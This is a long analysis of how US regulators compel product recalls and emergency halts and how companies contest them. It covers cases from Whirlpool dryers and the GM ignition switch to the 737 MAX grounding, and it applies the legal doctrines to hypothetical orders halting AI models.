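British officials needed much longer with Whirlpool. In November 2015 the company disclosed that lint in some of its tumble dryers, sold under names such as Hotpoint and Indesit, could touch the heating element and catch fire. The fault affected around five million machines. Whirlpool offered owners a free modification instead of a recall, and many waited months for an engineer. For more than a year it told them they could keep using the dryers if they stayed in the room. In June 2019 the government told Parliament it intended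 to serve a recall notice, with perhaps 500,000 unmodified machines still in homes. Whirlpool began a recall the following month, offering a free replacement as one of the remedies.

The US Agriculture Department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) cannot order a recall. It can ask a company to remove meat, poultry or egg products from sale, and it can issue a public health alert (FSIS, 2026). It issued 24 alerts in 2025, mostly for products no longer on sale (Food Poisoning Bulletin, 2026). Companies still have a reason to agree to a recall, because a plant may not sell meat without federal inspection and FSIS can suspend or withdraw its inspectors. That would close the plant, a far greater loss to most companies than one batch of beef.

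Threatening to suspend inspection works better for changing what a plant will make next than for recalling what it has already sold. In October 2013 FSIS threatened to suspend inspection at three Foster Farms chicken plants in California during a salmonella outbreak. The company changed its procedures and inspection continued, but it recalled no chicken until July 2014, after investigators tied an illness to a particular product. The outbreak sickened 634 people. Raw chicken may legally contain some salmonella, which weakened the government's case for a recall.

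### How companies can use the delay

General Motors took much longer to disclose a far deadlier defect. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small cars could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving if a knee or a heavy key ring jogged it. The engine then stalled, the power steering failed, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM engineers had found problems with the switch in 2001, before the Ion went on sale. In 2006 the company approved a stronger switch without giving it a new part number, and this later misled its own investigators when they compared older and newer cars.

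GM notified NHTSA in February 2014 and eventually recalled about 2.6 million of these cars. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. In May 2014 GM agreed to pay $35 million for reporting late, which was then the legal maximum for a related series of violations and equal to about two hours of its 2013 revenue. A 2015 settlement with the Justice Department cost another $900 million. Prosecutors said that some GM staff knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable airbags, and that the company then took about 20 months to tell the regulator, although the rules allow five working days.

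In 2007 a NHTSA official proposed investigating airbags that had failed to inflate in some GM cars. The agency decided against it and missed a chance to push for a recall. NHTSA was working from crash reports and complaints, while GM had the engineering files.

Recalls can also be delayed when the regulator knows of the danger. In June 2016, before finishing an audit of the FDA's food recalls, the health department's inspector general urged the agency to set deadlines for its own staff to request a recall and for companies to start one (HHS OIG, 2016). The auditors examined 30 of the 1,557 food recalls reported between October 2012 and May 2015, according to Food Safety News' *FDA chasing after voluntary recalls, but doesn't often take mandatory route* (2018). Companies took an average of 57 days to start a recall after the FDA learned of the potential hazard, and one took 303. The auditors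 chose the 30 recalls by judgment, so the average may not hold for the others. The FDA called the delays "unacceptable" but pointed to the thousands of recalls it had overseen in the period, Food Engineering reported.

More recent device cases in the GAO audit are similar. In November 2022 the FDA asked a manufacturer to remove unapproved diagnostic products from the market. The company started a recall only in August 2023, after a second, formal request. In 2023 an inspector discovered that another company's warming blankets were burning patients, which the company had not reported as required. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the recall began that December.

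A quick recall can still be weak. In 2022 the FDA alerted hospitals to a silicone breathing tube that could block a patient's airway. Two days later the manufacturer sent customers new advice on handling blockages, but it did not tell them to remove the tubes and stop using them until July 2024. By then it had received 77 complaints, with outcomes including brain injury and death.

### Are voluntary recalls faster?

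Defenders of the voluntary system can point to the number of recalls it produces. Officials could not have found thousands of device defects by themselves, let alone held a hearing on each. The FDA receives between two and four million reports of device problems a year, and its recall staff told GAO that they often lack time to read companies' progress reports. Companies know where they sent a product and usually understand the fault better than an inspector does. If companies contested the legal grounds for every recall, many cases would resemble the X-car case, which took 113 days in court.

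Companies also have little reason to fight most of the recalls they agree to. Nearly half of the CPSC's recalls in 2025 involved products that broke a federal rule, and those 208 recalls listed only two minor injuries and no deaths, according to Mays. Recalls rose 28% from the year before while the number of units recalled fell by half, which Mays took as a possible sign that the commission was catching products before they spread widely.

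Critics focus on cases where a company has a financial or reputational reason to resist. In Kiowa County Press' *Arizona consumer watchdogs warn of increasing product recalls* (2026), the consumer advocate Teresa Murray argues that the CPSC cannot force a recall without going to court, "and that takes years". The commission can order a recall itself after a formal hearing, but Murray is right that a contested case can take years, and companies know it. For medical devices, Senator Dick Durbin blamed "weakened enforcement authority" as well as staff cuts, according to CSPI's *The FDA rarely forces manufacturers to recall dangerous medical devices*.

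Nobody has compared similar hazards under the two systems, and a simple comparison of speed would mislead because the contested recalls are the hard ones. But the cases suggest that companies recall products quickly when the regulator can act quickly without their agreement. USPlabs recalled in three days under a law that let the FDA order an immediate stop. Peloton acted after the CPSC had alarmed its customers. Whirlpool faced no recall notice for three and a half years and spent that time sending out engineers.

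Penalties for late reporting affect how readily companies come forward. In November 2024 Ford agreed to a $165 million penalty, chiefly for recalling cars with faulty rearview cameras too late. In 2025 it issued at least 152 recalls, according to FOX 9's *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts*, breaking the record of 77 that General Motors set in 2014, the year of its ignition switch scandal. A jump in recalls after a penalty may therefore mean that a company is reporting defects sooner, not that its cars have become worse.

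### More warnings from a smaller commission

The CPSC now issues warnings much more often when it cannot get an agreement. It issued a record number of unilateral warnings in 2025 and presented them as proof that no "gag rule", meaning section 6(b), stops it from speaking (CPSC). A warning like the one about the slide playset can go out quickly, but it does little to a seller that can reopen under another name.

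Manufacturers object that a warning can ruin a product before anyone has proved a hazard. In August 2026 the National Association of Manufacturers told the CPSC it should adopt a procedure for determining that a hazard exists before it issues a warning, Product Safety Letter reported. Peloton made a similar complaint in 2021, but its own files turned out to support the commission.

Warnings increased during a period of turmoil in the agency's leadership. President Trump removed three of the five commissioners in May 2025, and a fourth left that August, leaving only the acting chairman, Peter Feldman. Because the departure would leave the commission without a quorum, the two had first voted to give the chairman nearly all of its powers. No court had ruled on whether the transfer was legal, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls, and Recent Enforcement Actions*. For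 the next year, any company facing a formal recall order could have challenged the authority of the single official behind it. The agency could still publish warnings, and it still had its port inspectors, whose numbers it increased by 12% in 2025.

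## What happens when a company fights an order?

When a company refuses a recall, the dispute can take years, and the product may stay on sale throughout unless officials can halt sales before a hearing and the courts leave their order in force. American judges have let governments act before a hearing for more than a century, but they have been less consistent about what happens next.

### Acting first and hearing the company later

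The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without "due process of law", which normally means notice and a chance to be heard beforehand. Dangerous goods are an old exception. In October 1906 Chicago health inspectors told a cold storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry, which they considered putrid and meant to destroy. The company refused. It said the birds were sound and would keep for three months, leaving ample time for a hearing, and that destroying them would destroy the evidence.

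Chicago won *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that officials may seize and destroy unfit food without a prior hearing because the owner can sue afterwards. The inspectors' finding doesn't bind the owner in that lawsuit, and the officers have a valid defense only if the jury agrees that the food was unfit.

The inspectors had also shut down the company's whole warehouse, which usually held about $2 million of goods, to make the company give up the poultry. The Court called this "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", although the company had dropped the point and the decision did not depend on it. By the same reasoning, an order against one dangerous AI model is easier to defend than one that closes all of its developer's services to force compliance.

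The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950), a case about a product that nobody called dangerous. Nutrilite was a food supplement, and its salesmen used a booklet that officials considered misleading. Between September and December 1948 the government seized shipments eleven times and filed a lawsuit with each seizure. The majority held that when only property is at stake, a hearing "at some stage" is enough. It conceded that the seizures could do a business irreparable damage, but reasoned that an indictment can too, and a grand jury doesn't hear the accused first. The distributor's protection was its right to have all eleven suits tried together.

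Justice Robert Jackson dissented. The trial court had found that officials brought cases in widely separated parts of the country to harass the company and hurt its business before any trial. It had also found that the product was harmless and had been on sale for years. The majority did not dispute those findings but held that the trial court had no power to review the officials' decision to seize the product.

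### Weighing a halt under Mathews v. Eldridge

Courts now usually decide how much process a person or company is due by weighing three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. The factors are the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. A court would usually weigh them if, for example, a regulator ordered a company to switch off that night a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 50,000 conversations, and offered a hearing ten days later.

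The company's interest is ten days of revenue, plus any customers who leave and don't return. That loss is serious, but George Eldridge had lost income he lived on and the Court still ruled against him. A start-up with a single product would have a stronger claim, because it might fail before the hearing. Users would have a weaker claim than the company. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government cut off the home's funding, even though they might have to move. Customers can still try other legal routes, as in the lawsuit over the June 2026 order against two frontier models.

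The risk of a mistake is the company's best argument. A laboratory can test a food sample for salmonella in a day or two and repeat the test if anyone doubts it, but the case against the chatbot rests on a sample of conversations and experts' opinions of the replies. Letting the company submit its own logs and a written answer within 48 hours would catch some errors with little delay. The wait for the later hearing matters too. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer after one of the horses tested positive for a drug. The Court accepted the suspension without a prior hearing, but ruled against the state because its law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards.

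The government's interest depends on what could happen during the ten days. At 10 million conversations a day, the chatbot would give about 2,000 more dangerous answers. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court upheld a law under which inspectors could stop a dangerous coal mine immediately. The law gave inspectors specific criteria and required a response within five days to a mine owner's request for temporary relief. A regulator that had known about the chatbot's error rate for a year would find it harder to explain why it couldn't wait another two days.

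A court would therefore probably uphold the order if the trigger was specific and the hearing came on time. The food and device laws follow this pattern, with hearings within 2 and 10 days respectively. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of possible limits on AI development, suggests that the due process risk is negligible for a system that approves models before release. It still advises lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and from when. A developer whose model is already in use has a stronger claim to a hearing than an applicant because it has more to lose, including contracts and customers.

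### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, but lost sales almost never qualify for it. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, even ones that traders had owned before the ban, because the owners could still keep, display or give them away. *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) strengthened landowners' claims when a regulation leaves their land worthless, but the majority added that owners of ordinary goods should expect that a new rule may make those goods worthless.

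Courts decide most other takings claims under a looser test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), weighing the size of the loss, the investor's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. A company in a regulated industry has trouble with the expectations factor because it knew that regulators could intervene. Temporary halts are even harder to challenge as takings. In 2002 the Supreme Court declined to treat a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking.

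The result changes if the government takes the goods for itself. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court required compensation under a program that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. An order to stop serving an AI model resembles the ban on selling eagle feathers, while an order to hand the weights to an agency for its own use would resemble the raisin program.

A company may get no compensation even if the government was wrong. In March 1989 the FDA reported traces of cyanide in two Chilean grapes and held up fruit from all of Chile. Growers and importers sued, alleging that the laboratory had botched the tests, but a federal appeals court rejected their case in 1995 because the law shields officials' policy judgments from damages claims. In 1908 the Supreme Court had excused the lack of a hearing on the assumption that the owner could recover the loss later.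 That assumption is often false when the order comes from a federal agency, which makes a quick hearing more important.

### Five long disputes

In the cases below, only Amazon's products left sale at the start, and Amazon removed them itself.

| Product | First formal step | Outcome | Product's status meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen magnets | CPSC complaint, August 2012 | Mandatory recall, August 2021 | An administrative judge allowed sales with warnings in 2016 |
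| Goods shipped by Amazon for other sellers | CPSC complaint, July 2021 | Court upheld the order, November 2026 | Amazon had already blocked sales |
| ARC airbag inflators | NHTSA recall request, 2023 | No recall order by April 2026 | Installed in cars on the road |
| Juul e-cigarettes | FDA order, June 2022 | FDA authorized sales, July 2025 | On sale |
| Makena, a pregnancy drug | FDA proposal, October 2020 | FDA withdrew approval, April 2023 | On sale |

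Zen Magnets sold sets of small, very strong magnetic balls as desk toys for adults. Children swallowed the balls, which attracted each other through the walls of the gut and tore it. In August 2012 the CPSC's staff filed a complaint against Zen and two other companies, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado in *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*. The other two settled in 2014.

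Zen had its hearing that December. In March 2016 the administrative judge found that the magnets were not a substantial hazard if they carried proper warnings. He ordered a recall only of magnets sold without those warnings. The staff appealed to the commissioners, who overruled him in October 2017 and found that no warning could make the magnets safe. Zen sued within two weeks, and the commission agreed to suspend part of its order while the case went on.

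The federal judge upheld the commission's reasoning in June 2018. Like the judges in the GM wheels case, he accepted that a defect can arise from misuse that the maker should have foreseen. But he reversed the order because one commissioner, Robert Adler, had made public remarks about Zen that he considered biased, and told the commission to hear the appeal again without Adler. Both sides appealed. In *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), the Tenth Circuit found no denial of due process. Commissioners may write a safety rule for an industry and later judge one company on similar facts, as long as they can still decide its case fairly.

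A year later, nine years after the complaint, the CPSC announced a mandatory recall of 10 million magnets. Its *Ingestion of High-Powered Magnetic Balls and Magnetic Cubes Poses Serious Risk* (2021) quotes Adler, by then acting chairman. American emergency rooms treated an estimated 4,500 cases of people swallowing this kind of magnet, across all brands, between 2009 and 2018.

In 2020 and 2021 the CPSC warned Amazon about hair dryers without protection against electrocution, carbon monoxide detectors that didn't work and children's sleepwear that failed flammability standards. Other companies had sold them on Amazon's site, and Amazon had stored and shipped them. Amazon's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) states that the company blocked sales immediately, destroyed its stock, wrote to all 376,009 buyers and credited their accounts with the full price.

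The CPSC sued anyway, in its own administrative court, in July 2021. It wanted a ruling that Amazon was a "distributor" with a legal duty to recall such goods. Amazon said it was only a "third-party logistics provider", like a delivery firm, and so exempt under the statute. The commissioners decided against the company in July 2024 and finalized the details of the recall in January 2025. Two of them said the case had taken more than three and a half years of commission work.

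The January 2025 order required Amazon to issue new notices and to refund customers who destroyed the products. Amazon objected that it had already refunded everyone, and that buyers would have waited until 2025 for their money if only refunds ordered by the commission counted. The commission essentially replied that an unconditional refund gives people no reason to throw away a faulty detector.

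On 24 November 2026 a federal judge in Maryland ruled for the CPSC and dismissed Amazon's suit. The judge issued the ruling under seal, so the reasons are not public. Amazon told Dow Jones that it had already carried out many of the remedies and was reviewing its options, including an appeal. By then the dispute had lasted more than five years, and the products were already off Amazon's site when it began.

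NHTSA started investigating ARC Automotive's airbag inflators in 2015, after one ruptured in a Kia in Canada and another in a Chrysler minivan in the United States. A ruptured inflator throws metal fragments at the driver. In 2023 the agency asked ARC for a voluntary recall. ARC refused, said NHTSA was exceeding its authority, and described the ruptures as "occasional or isolated failures", Government Fleet reported.

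In September 2023 NHTSA issued an initial decision that about 52 million inflators were defective, and on 5 October it held a public meeting. Carmakers, who would have had to do most of the repairs, objected that December. At the end of July 2024 the agency issued a second, more detailed initial decision, partly to cover every manufacturer that a recall would affect, and allowed another 30 days for replies. In December 2024 it put the recall on hold and said it needed to investigate further.

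Known US casualties stood at one death and seven injuries. That is a small number for 50 million inflators, although an inflator can rupture only when it fires, and most never will. In the wheels case the government could point to hundreds of failures. With so few failures here, the government has to convince a judge that they come from a fault common to all 50 million inflators. A recall that size would be the second largest in American history.

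NHTSA moved much faster against another air bag inflator in 2026. The part, marked DTN60DB, had ruptured in twelve known crashes, killing ten people and severely injuring two. Unknown importers had probably brought it into the country illegally. The agency allowed 15 days for comments and issued its final order 27 days after the initial decision, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*. The named manufacturer said the parts might be counterfeit, so no company had much reason to defend them.

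Juul's e-cigarettes had stayed on the market while the FDA reviewed the company's application for permission to sell them. On 23 June 2022 the FDA rejected the application and ordered Juul to stop selling its products and pull them from shops. The agency said the data on whether harmful chemicals leached from the pods were incomplete and conflicting. It also said it had no clinical information pointing to an immediate hazard.

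Juul went to the D.C. Circuit the next day and said the FDA had overlooked thousands of pages of its data. The judges suspended the order within hours to give themselves time to read the papers. The FDA had admitted that there was no immediate hazard, which made the suspension easier to grant. On 5 July the FDA suspended its own order, saying that some scientific issues needed more review. It cancelled the order in June 2024, and in July 2025 it authorized the device with tobacco and menthol pods. If the FDA's final view is right, the court's quick action saved a lawful business from an order based on an unfinished review.

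The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth, under accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence if it then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. The confirming trial, of about 1,700 women, found no benefit. About 11% of women gave birth before 35 weeks in both the Makena group and the placebo group. In October 2019 a panel of outside advisers voted 9 to 7 to recommend withdrawing the drug.

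The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing its approval of Makena in October 2020. The drug's owner asked for a hearing, as the law allowed, and the agency held it two years later. Its advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. In March 2023 the company, Covis, offered to withdraw the drug but wanted months to wind down sales. The FDA refused and ended the approval immediately on 6 April 2023. Doctors had kept prescribing the drug for more than three years after a trial failed to show that it worked.

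Congress had changed the law in a December 2022 spending bill. For drugs with accelerated approval, the FDA no longer has to hold that kind of hearing. It must explain its proposal, take public comments, offer the company a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and consider a written appeal. It can also require the confirming trial to be under way before it approves the drug. The change is a useful model because the company can still respond but can no longer use the process to keep selling the drug for years. Some AI bills likewise write appeal rights and deadlines into the power itself.

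### Weaker deference and challenged commissions

Three lines of Supreme Court decisions have made orders easier to attack since 2020. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The judge in the Zen case had given the commission broad latitude to interpret the word "defect", and a company could now challenge that interpretation more strongly. Judges still defer to agencies on facts, so the finding that warnings don't stop children swallowing magnets would probably survive.

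The loss of judicial deference matters most when an agency applies an old statute to a new kind of business. The CPSC's acting chairman admitted in 2021 that the law was "not perfectly clear" on Amazon's shipping service. The commission still won without deference, at least in the first court. Mark and Scher expect agencies to need new legislation before they can restrict AI models, because courts also want clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic importance.

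*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) gave people accused of securities fraud a right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties. It has little direct effect on recall orders, because a recall is not a fine and the CPSC already has to seek civil penalties in court. Amazon cited the case in arguing more broadly that the commissioners had acted as prosecutor and judge in the same proceeding. The Tenth Circuit rejected a similar argument from Zen, and long-standing Supreme Court precedent allows agencies to combine the roles.

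Companies have also challenged the law that lets the president remove a CPSC commissioner only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. Leachco, a maker of infant loungers, asked the courts to stop a recall proceeding, arguing that this limit on removal was unconstitutional. The Tenth Circuit refused in *Leachco, Inc. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2024). The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, was more sympathetic in August 2025, when it blocked labor board cases against SpaceX and two other employers. Whether a proceeding continues may therefore depend on where the company can sue.

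President Trump also tested the limit on removal when he fired three commissioners in 2025. A trial judge reinstated them, but in July 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the removals to take effect while the case went on. That December, it heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerns the same protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Even a company that is right about the statute gains little unless it can show, under *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), that the limit on removal actually harmed it, for instance because the president wanted to fire the officials who issued the order and couldn't. Amazon made the removal argument too, and the Maryland court still dismissed its whole complaint.

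Courts can also review the softer measures that agencies use when they lack an order. A federal judge in Washington told the CPSC to reconsider its warning against weighted blankets for infants because it had not adequately explained its position or its refusal to retract the warning.

### When the product is speech

A software company can often claim that its product is a form of expression, which gives it a First Amendment argument that ordinary manufacturers, such as treadmill makers, lack.

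*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the main precedent. A 2024 law barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner ByteDance sold it by 19 January 2025. The company and a group of users argued that this silenced them. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It used intermediate scrutiny, which a law passes if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

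The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law. The justices held that Congress had a good reason to stop a foreign adversary from collecting data on millions of Americans, and that the law didn't depend on what anyone said on the app. They stressed that the ruling was narrow and rested on the app's scale and foreign control. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held outright that the First Amendment applied, and Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral.

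TikTok lost its constitutional challenge to the US law requiring its sale or ban on 17 January 2025, and the app was unavailable in the United States for part of that weekend. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and extended that order repeatedly until a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American business in January 2026. The halt hardly took effect, even though the court had upheld the law.

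A court could apply the TikTok reasoning to an AI halt justified by a security flaw or by the system's help with weapons. That reasoning could not support an order issued because officials disliked a chatbot's political answers, since judges almost always strike down laws that restrict speech based on its content.

Lawyers disagree about which parts of an AI system count as speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms, the methods researchers write down and discuss, but not the weights. They rely on the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999 because cryptographers read source code to exchange ideas. It did not extend the ruling to object code, the version that only machines read. Weights look more like object code, since nobody learns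 an idea by reading billions of numbers. *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never reheard it.

The case for protecting weights is that publishing them lets other researchers study, test and build on a model, much as Bernstein's readers did with source code. Even if weights were protected, a court might still uphold an order to halt a system. In 2001 the Second Circuit, another appeals court, accepted that a program for cracking DVD encryption was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did.

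Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech is a separate question. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally covers it, largely because users have a right to receive information and to use tools to speak. Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that no person chooses or even knows the particular words, so no one is speaking. Mark and Scher take a position between these two. They would protect text that a person creates with a model but give the model no rights of its own. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech, but she allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive it.

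If a court does find protected speech, the timing of an order matters more, because courts most distrust a "prior restraint", which stops speech before publication. Mark and Scher think a ban on publishing AI research would face the strictest test, which requires the government to show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. They expect limits on releasing weights or offering a model through an API to face a milder test, which courts developed for film licensing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court required a film censor to act within a short fixed time, go to court itself to keep a film off the screen, and get a prompt ruling. Under those rules, an agency that halted a chatbot would have to sue rather than wait for the company to do so.

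## How do emergency stops work, and how are they lifted?

An official can issue an emergency order within hours on incomplete evidence. Lifting one usually takes longer, because somebody has to show that the product is safe to use again, and the order may not define what counts as proof. Aircraft groundings are the best-documented cases.

### Four days in March 2019

The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The suspected cause was MCAS, a flight-control function that could push the nose down repeatedly if a single sensor gave a false reading. On 7 November the FAA told airlines to add instructions for handling such a dive to their flight manuals. Aerospace America (2019) reported that the directive did not mention MCAS. The FAA estimated that without a repair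 the growing fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, or roughly one every three years. The agency relied on the instructions while Boeing rewrote the software.

On Sunday 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. Airlines worldwide were then flying 387 of the aircraft, 74 of them in the United States.

China grounded its MAX fleet on Monday. The FAA told foreign regulators the same day that it had received no data that would let it draw conclusions or act. On Tuesday Britain, Ireland and many others closed their airspace to the MAX, and the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, suspended flights from 19:00 UTC. At 6:10 that evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft", according to the House Transportation Committee. Elwell later told senators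 that the FAA had searched pilots' safety reports for control problems on the MAX and found none attributed to MCAS (*The State of Airline Safety*, 2019).

Some FAA engineers in Seattle disagreed. In a draft dated 12 March, according to Shepardson of Reuters, one estimated that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times the level in FAA guidelines. An FAA official said this suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days, or about 0.5% a day. AP (2023) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found that managers never reviewed the draft because it lacked detailed flight data.

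The evidence changed on Wednesday 13 March. Canada grounded the aircraft that morning. Boeing then called Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, and showed him the two flight paths overlaid. Air Transport World reported that the satellite-tracking company Aireon had refined its data on the Ethiopian flight. Searchers had also found a part from the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were retracted, as they must be for MCAS to activate. Bahrami went to Elwell's office and said the fleet had to be grounded. The order came at 3 p.m. According to Business Jet Traveler, Boeing said it had itself recommended a suspension that day.

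The countries that acted on Monday and Tuesday decided differently from the FAA because they treated missing information differently, not because they had better evidence. EASA's *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019) justified the European suspension on the ground that similar causes "cannot be excluded". Katz, Jasper and García Pérez (2019) reported that Britain called its ban precautionary because it had no information from the flight recorders. The FAA treated the same gap as a reason to wait. It was the last major regulator to act, but its delay probably mattered less than the 132 days between the crashes, when every regulator let the MAX keep flying.

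### What the grounding order contained

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX with an emergency order of prohibition, which took effect immediately and without a hearing. By statute, the head of the FAA can issue such an order after determining that an air safety emergency exists. The FAA based the order on "some similarities" between the crashes that warranted investigating a possible shared cause, not on a finding that the MAX was defective.

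The FAA's 2019 order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes*, covered U.S. airlines everywhere and any operator in U.S. territory. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but not take off again. Airlines could get permits to fly empty aircraft to storage or repair, and Boeing could get certificates to test design changes. An airline that disobeyed risked losing its licence to operate, and a pilot could be fined up to $1,466 per flight or lose their certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

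The order had no end date and would last until the FAA's head decided the prohibition was "no longer necessary to address an emergency". It named no repair or test that would satisfy this condition. The statute does require the FAA to begin a proceeding about the emergency immediately and to give it priority where practicable.

### Twenty months to return

The grounding of the Boeing 737 Max was the longest of any jetliner in U.S. history, according to *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020). Boeing had submitted a software fix for the main fault before the second crash, but the grounding lasted longer because engineers then examined much more of the aircraft and found other problems. In January 2020, two flight computers failed to start on a test aircraft with the new software, although the software had worked in simulators. Wires ran too close together in about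 a dozen places, and the FAA refused Boeing's request to leave them there. Boeing also found rags, tools and other debris in about half of the roughly 400 undelivered aircraft it inspected.

The FAA also set a much higher standard for lifting the order than for issuing it. A possible shared cause had been enough to ground the MAX, but the FAA said it would lift the order only when its experts were satisfied that the aircraft met certification standards. It refused to set a date. In December 2019 its new head, Steve Dickson, told Boeing that the company's hoped-for schedule was unrealistic. By January 2020 Boeing put its costs from the grounding at more than $18 billion.

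On 18 November 2020 Dickson signed the order lifting the grounding, and the FAA issued a directive listing the work each aircraft needed. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) requires new software that takes readings from two sensors instead of one. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS shuts off for the rest of the flight. MCAS can activate only once in each event, and it can push the nose down only as far as the pilot can correct with the control column alone. Airlines also had to separate the wiring, test the sensors and make a trial flight in every aircraft. Pilots needed simulator training, which Boeing had promised its customers would not be necessary.

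An independent board checked the work. Its members included experts from NASA and the Air Force, along with FAA specialists who had no part in the first certification. The FAA resolved every finding that the board considered necessary to fix before the aircraft returned to service. Regulators from Canada, Brazil and the EU joined the FAA in evaluating the training and procedures, using airline pilots of varied experience. Dickson took the new training and flew the aircraft himself before signing the order to lift the grounding (FAA (2021)).

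The fleet returned gradually after Dickson's signature because the FAA still had to approve each airline's training program and individually inspect the aircraft built during the grounding. American Airlines carried the first U.S. passengers on 29 December. Other countries decided for themselves. Canada and the EU cleared the MAX in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

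### Groundings with a quicker exit

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX soon after takeoff. The bolts that should have held it were missing. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*.

This time the agency used an emergency airworthiness directive, which forbade flight until the operator had inspected the aircraft and made any repairs by a method the FAA approved, so the order itself set the conditions for returning to service. The FAA had airlines inspect 40 aircraft first, used the results to settle the method, and approved it on 24 January, 18 days after the grounding. Each aircraft could return to service once it passed inspection.

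The inspections could show whether a particular plug was secure but not why a new aircraft had left the factory without the bolts. The FAA dealt with the factory separately by barring Boeing from increasing MAX production, and that limit stayed in place long after the aircraft were flying again. In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* judged the agency's oversight of Boeing's production ineffective. If the FAA had grounded the 737-9 until it fixed its oversight, the aircraft might have stayed grounded for years.

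On 25 May 1979 an engine tore off an American Airlines DC-10 at Chicago, and 273 people died. The FAA ordered inspections, but mechanics kept finding cracks in the structures that hold the engines, so on 6 June the agency suspended the DC-10's type certificate, the approval of its design. Investigators traced the damage to a shortcut in which mechanics removed the engine and its mounting as one piece, often with a forklift. The FAA banned the practice, set a schedule of inspections and restored the certificate on 13 July.

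European regulators had let their own DC-10s fly again in June, but the FAA kept foreign DC-10s out of U.S. airspace until July. A British airline sued, and in 1981 a federal appeals court ruled that the FAA had broken an aviation treaty that required it to accept other countries' certificates unless their standards fell below an international minimum. The FAA relied on the same treaty for foreign aircraft when it lifted the MAX order in 2020.

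The FAA let the Boeing 787 fly again without knowing why its batteries had failed. It had grounded the plane in January 2013 after two battery failures, one of them a fire. Investigators could not find the cause, so Boeing redesigned the battery and put it in a steel box. The box was required to contain a fire and vent the smoke outside, according to a later Senate Commerce Committee account. The FAA accepted the design that April.

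### Emergency powers over chemicals and medicines

The EPA's emergency suspension of the weedkiller DCPA took effect immediately in August 2024, but it followed eleven years of requests for data. In January 2013 the agency required the only manufacturer, AMVAC, to submit more than 20 studies by January 2016. AMVAC did not submit one of them, on how the chemical affects the thyroid in developing young, until August 2022. That study showed that fetuses were at risk from doses far lower than those that harmed adults. In humans, a shortage of thyroid hormone before birth can reduce birth weight and IQ.

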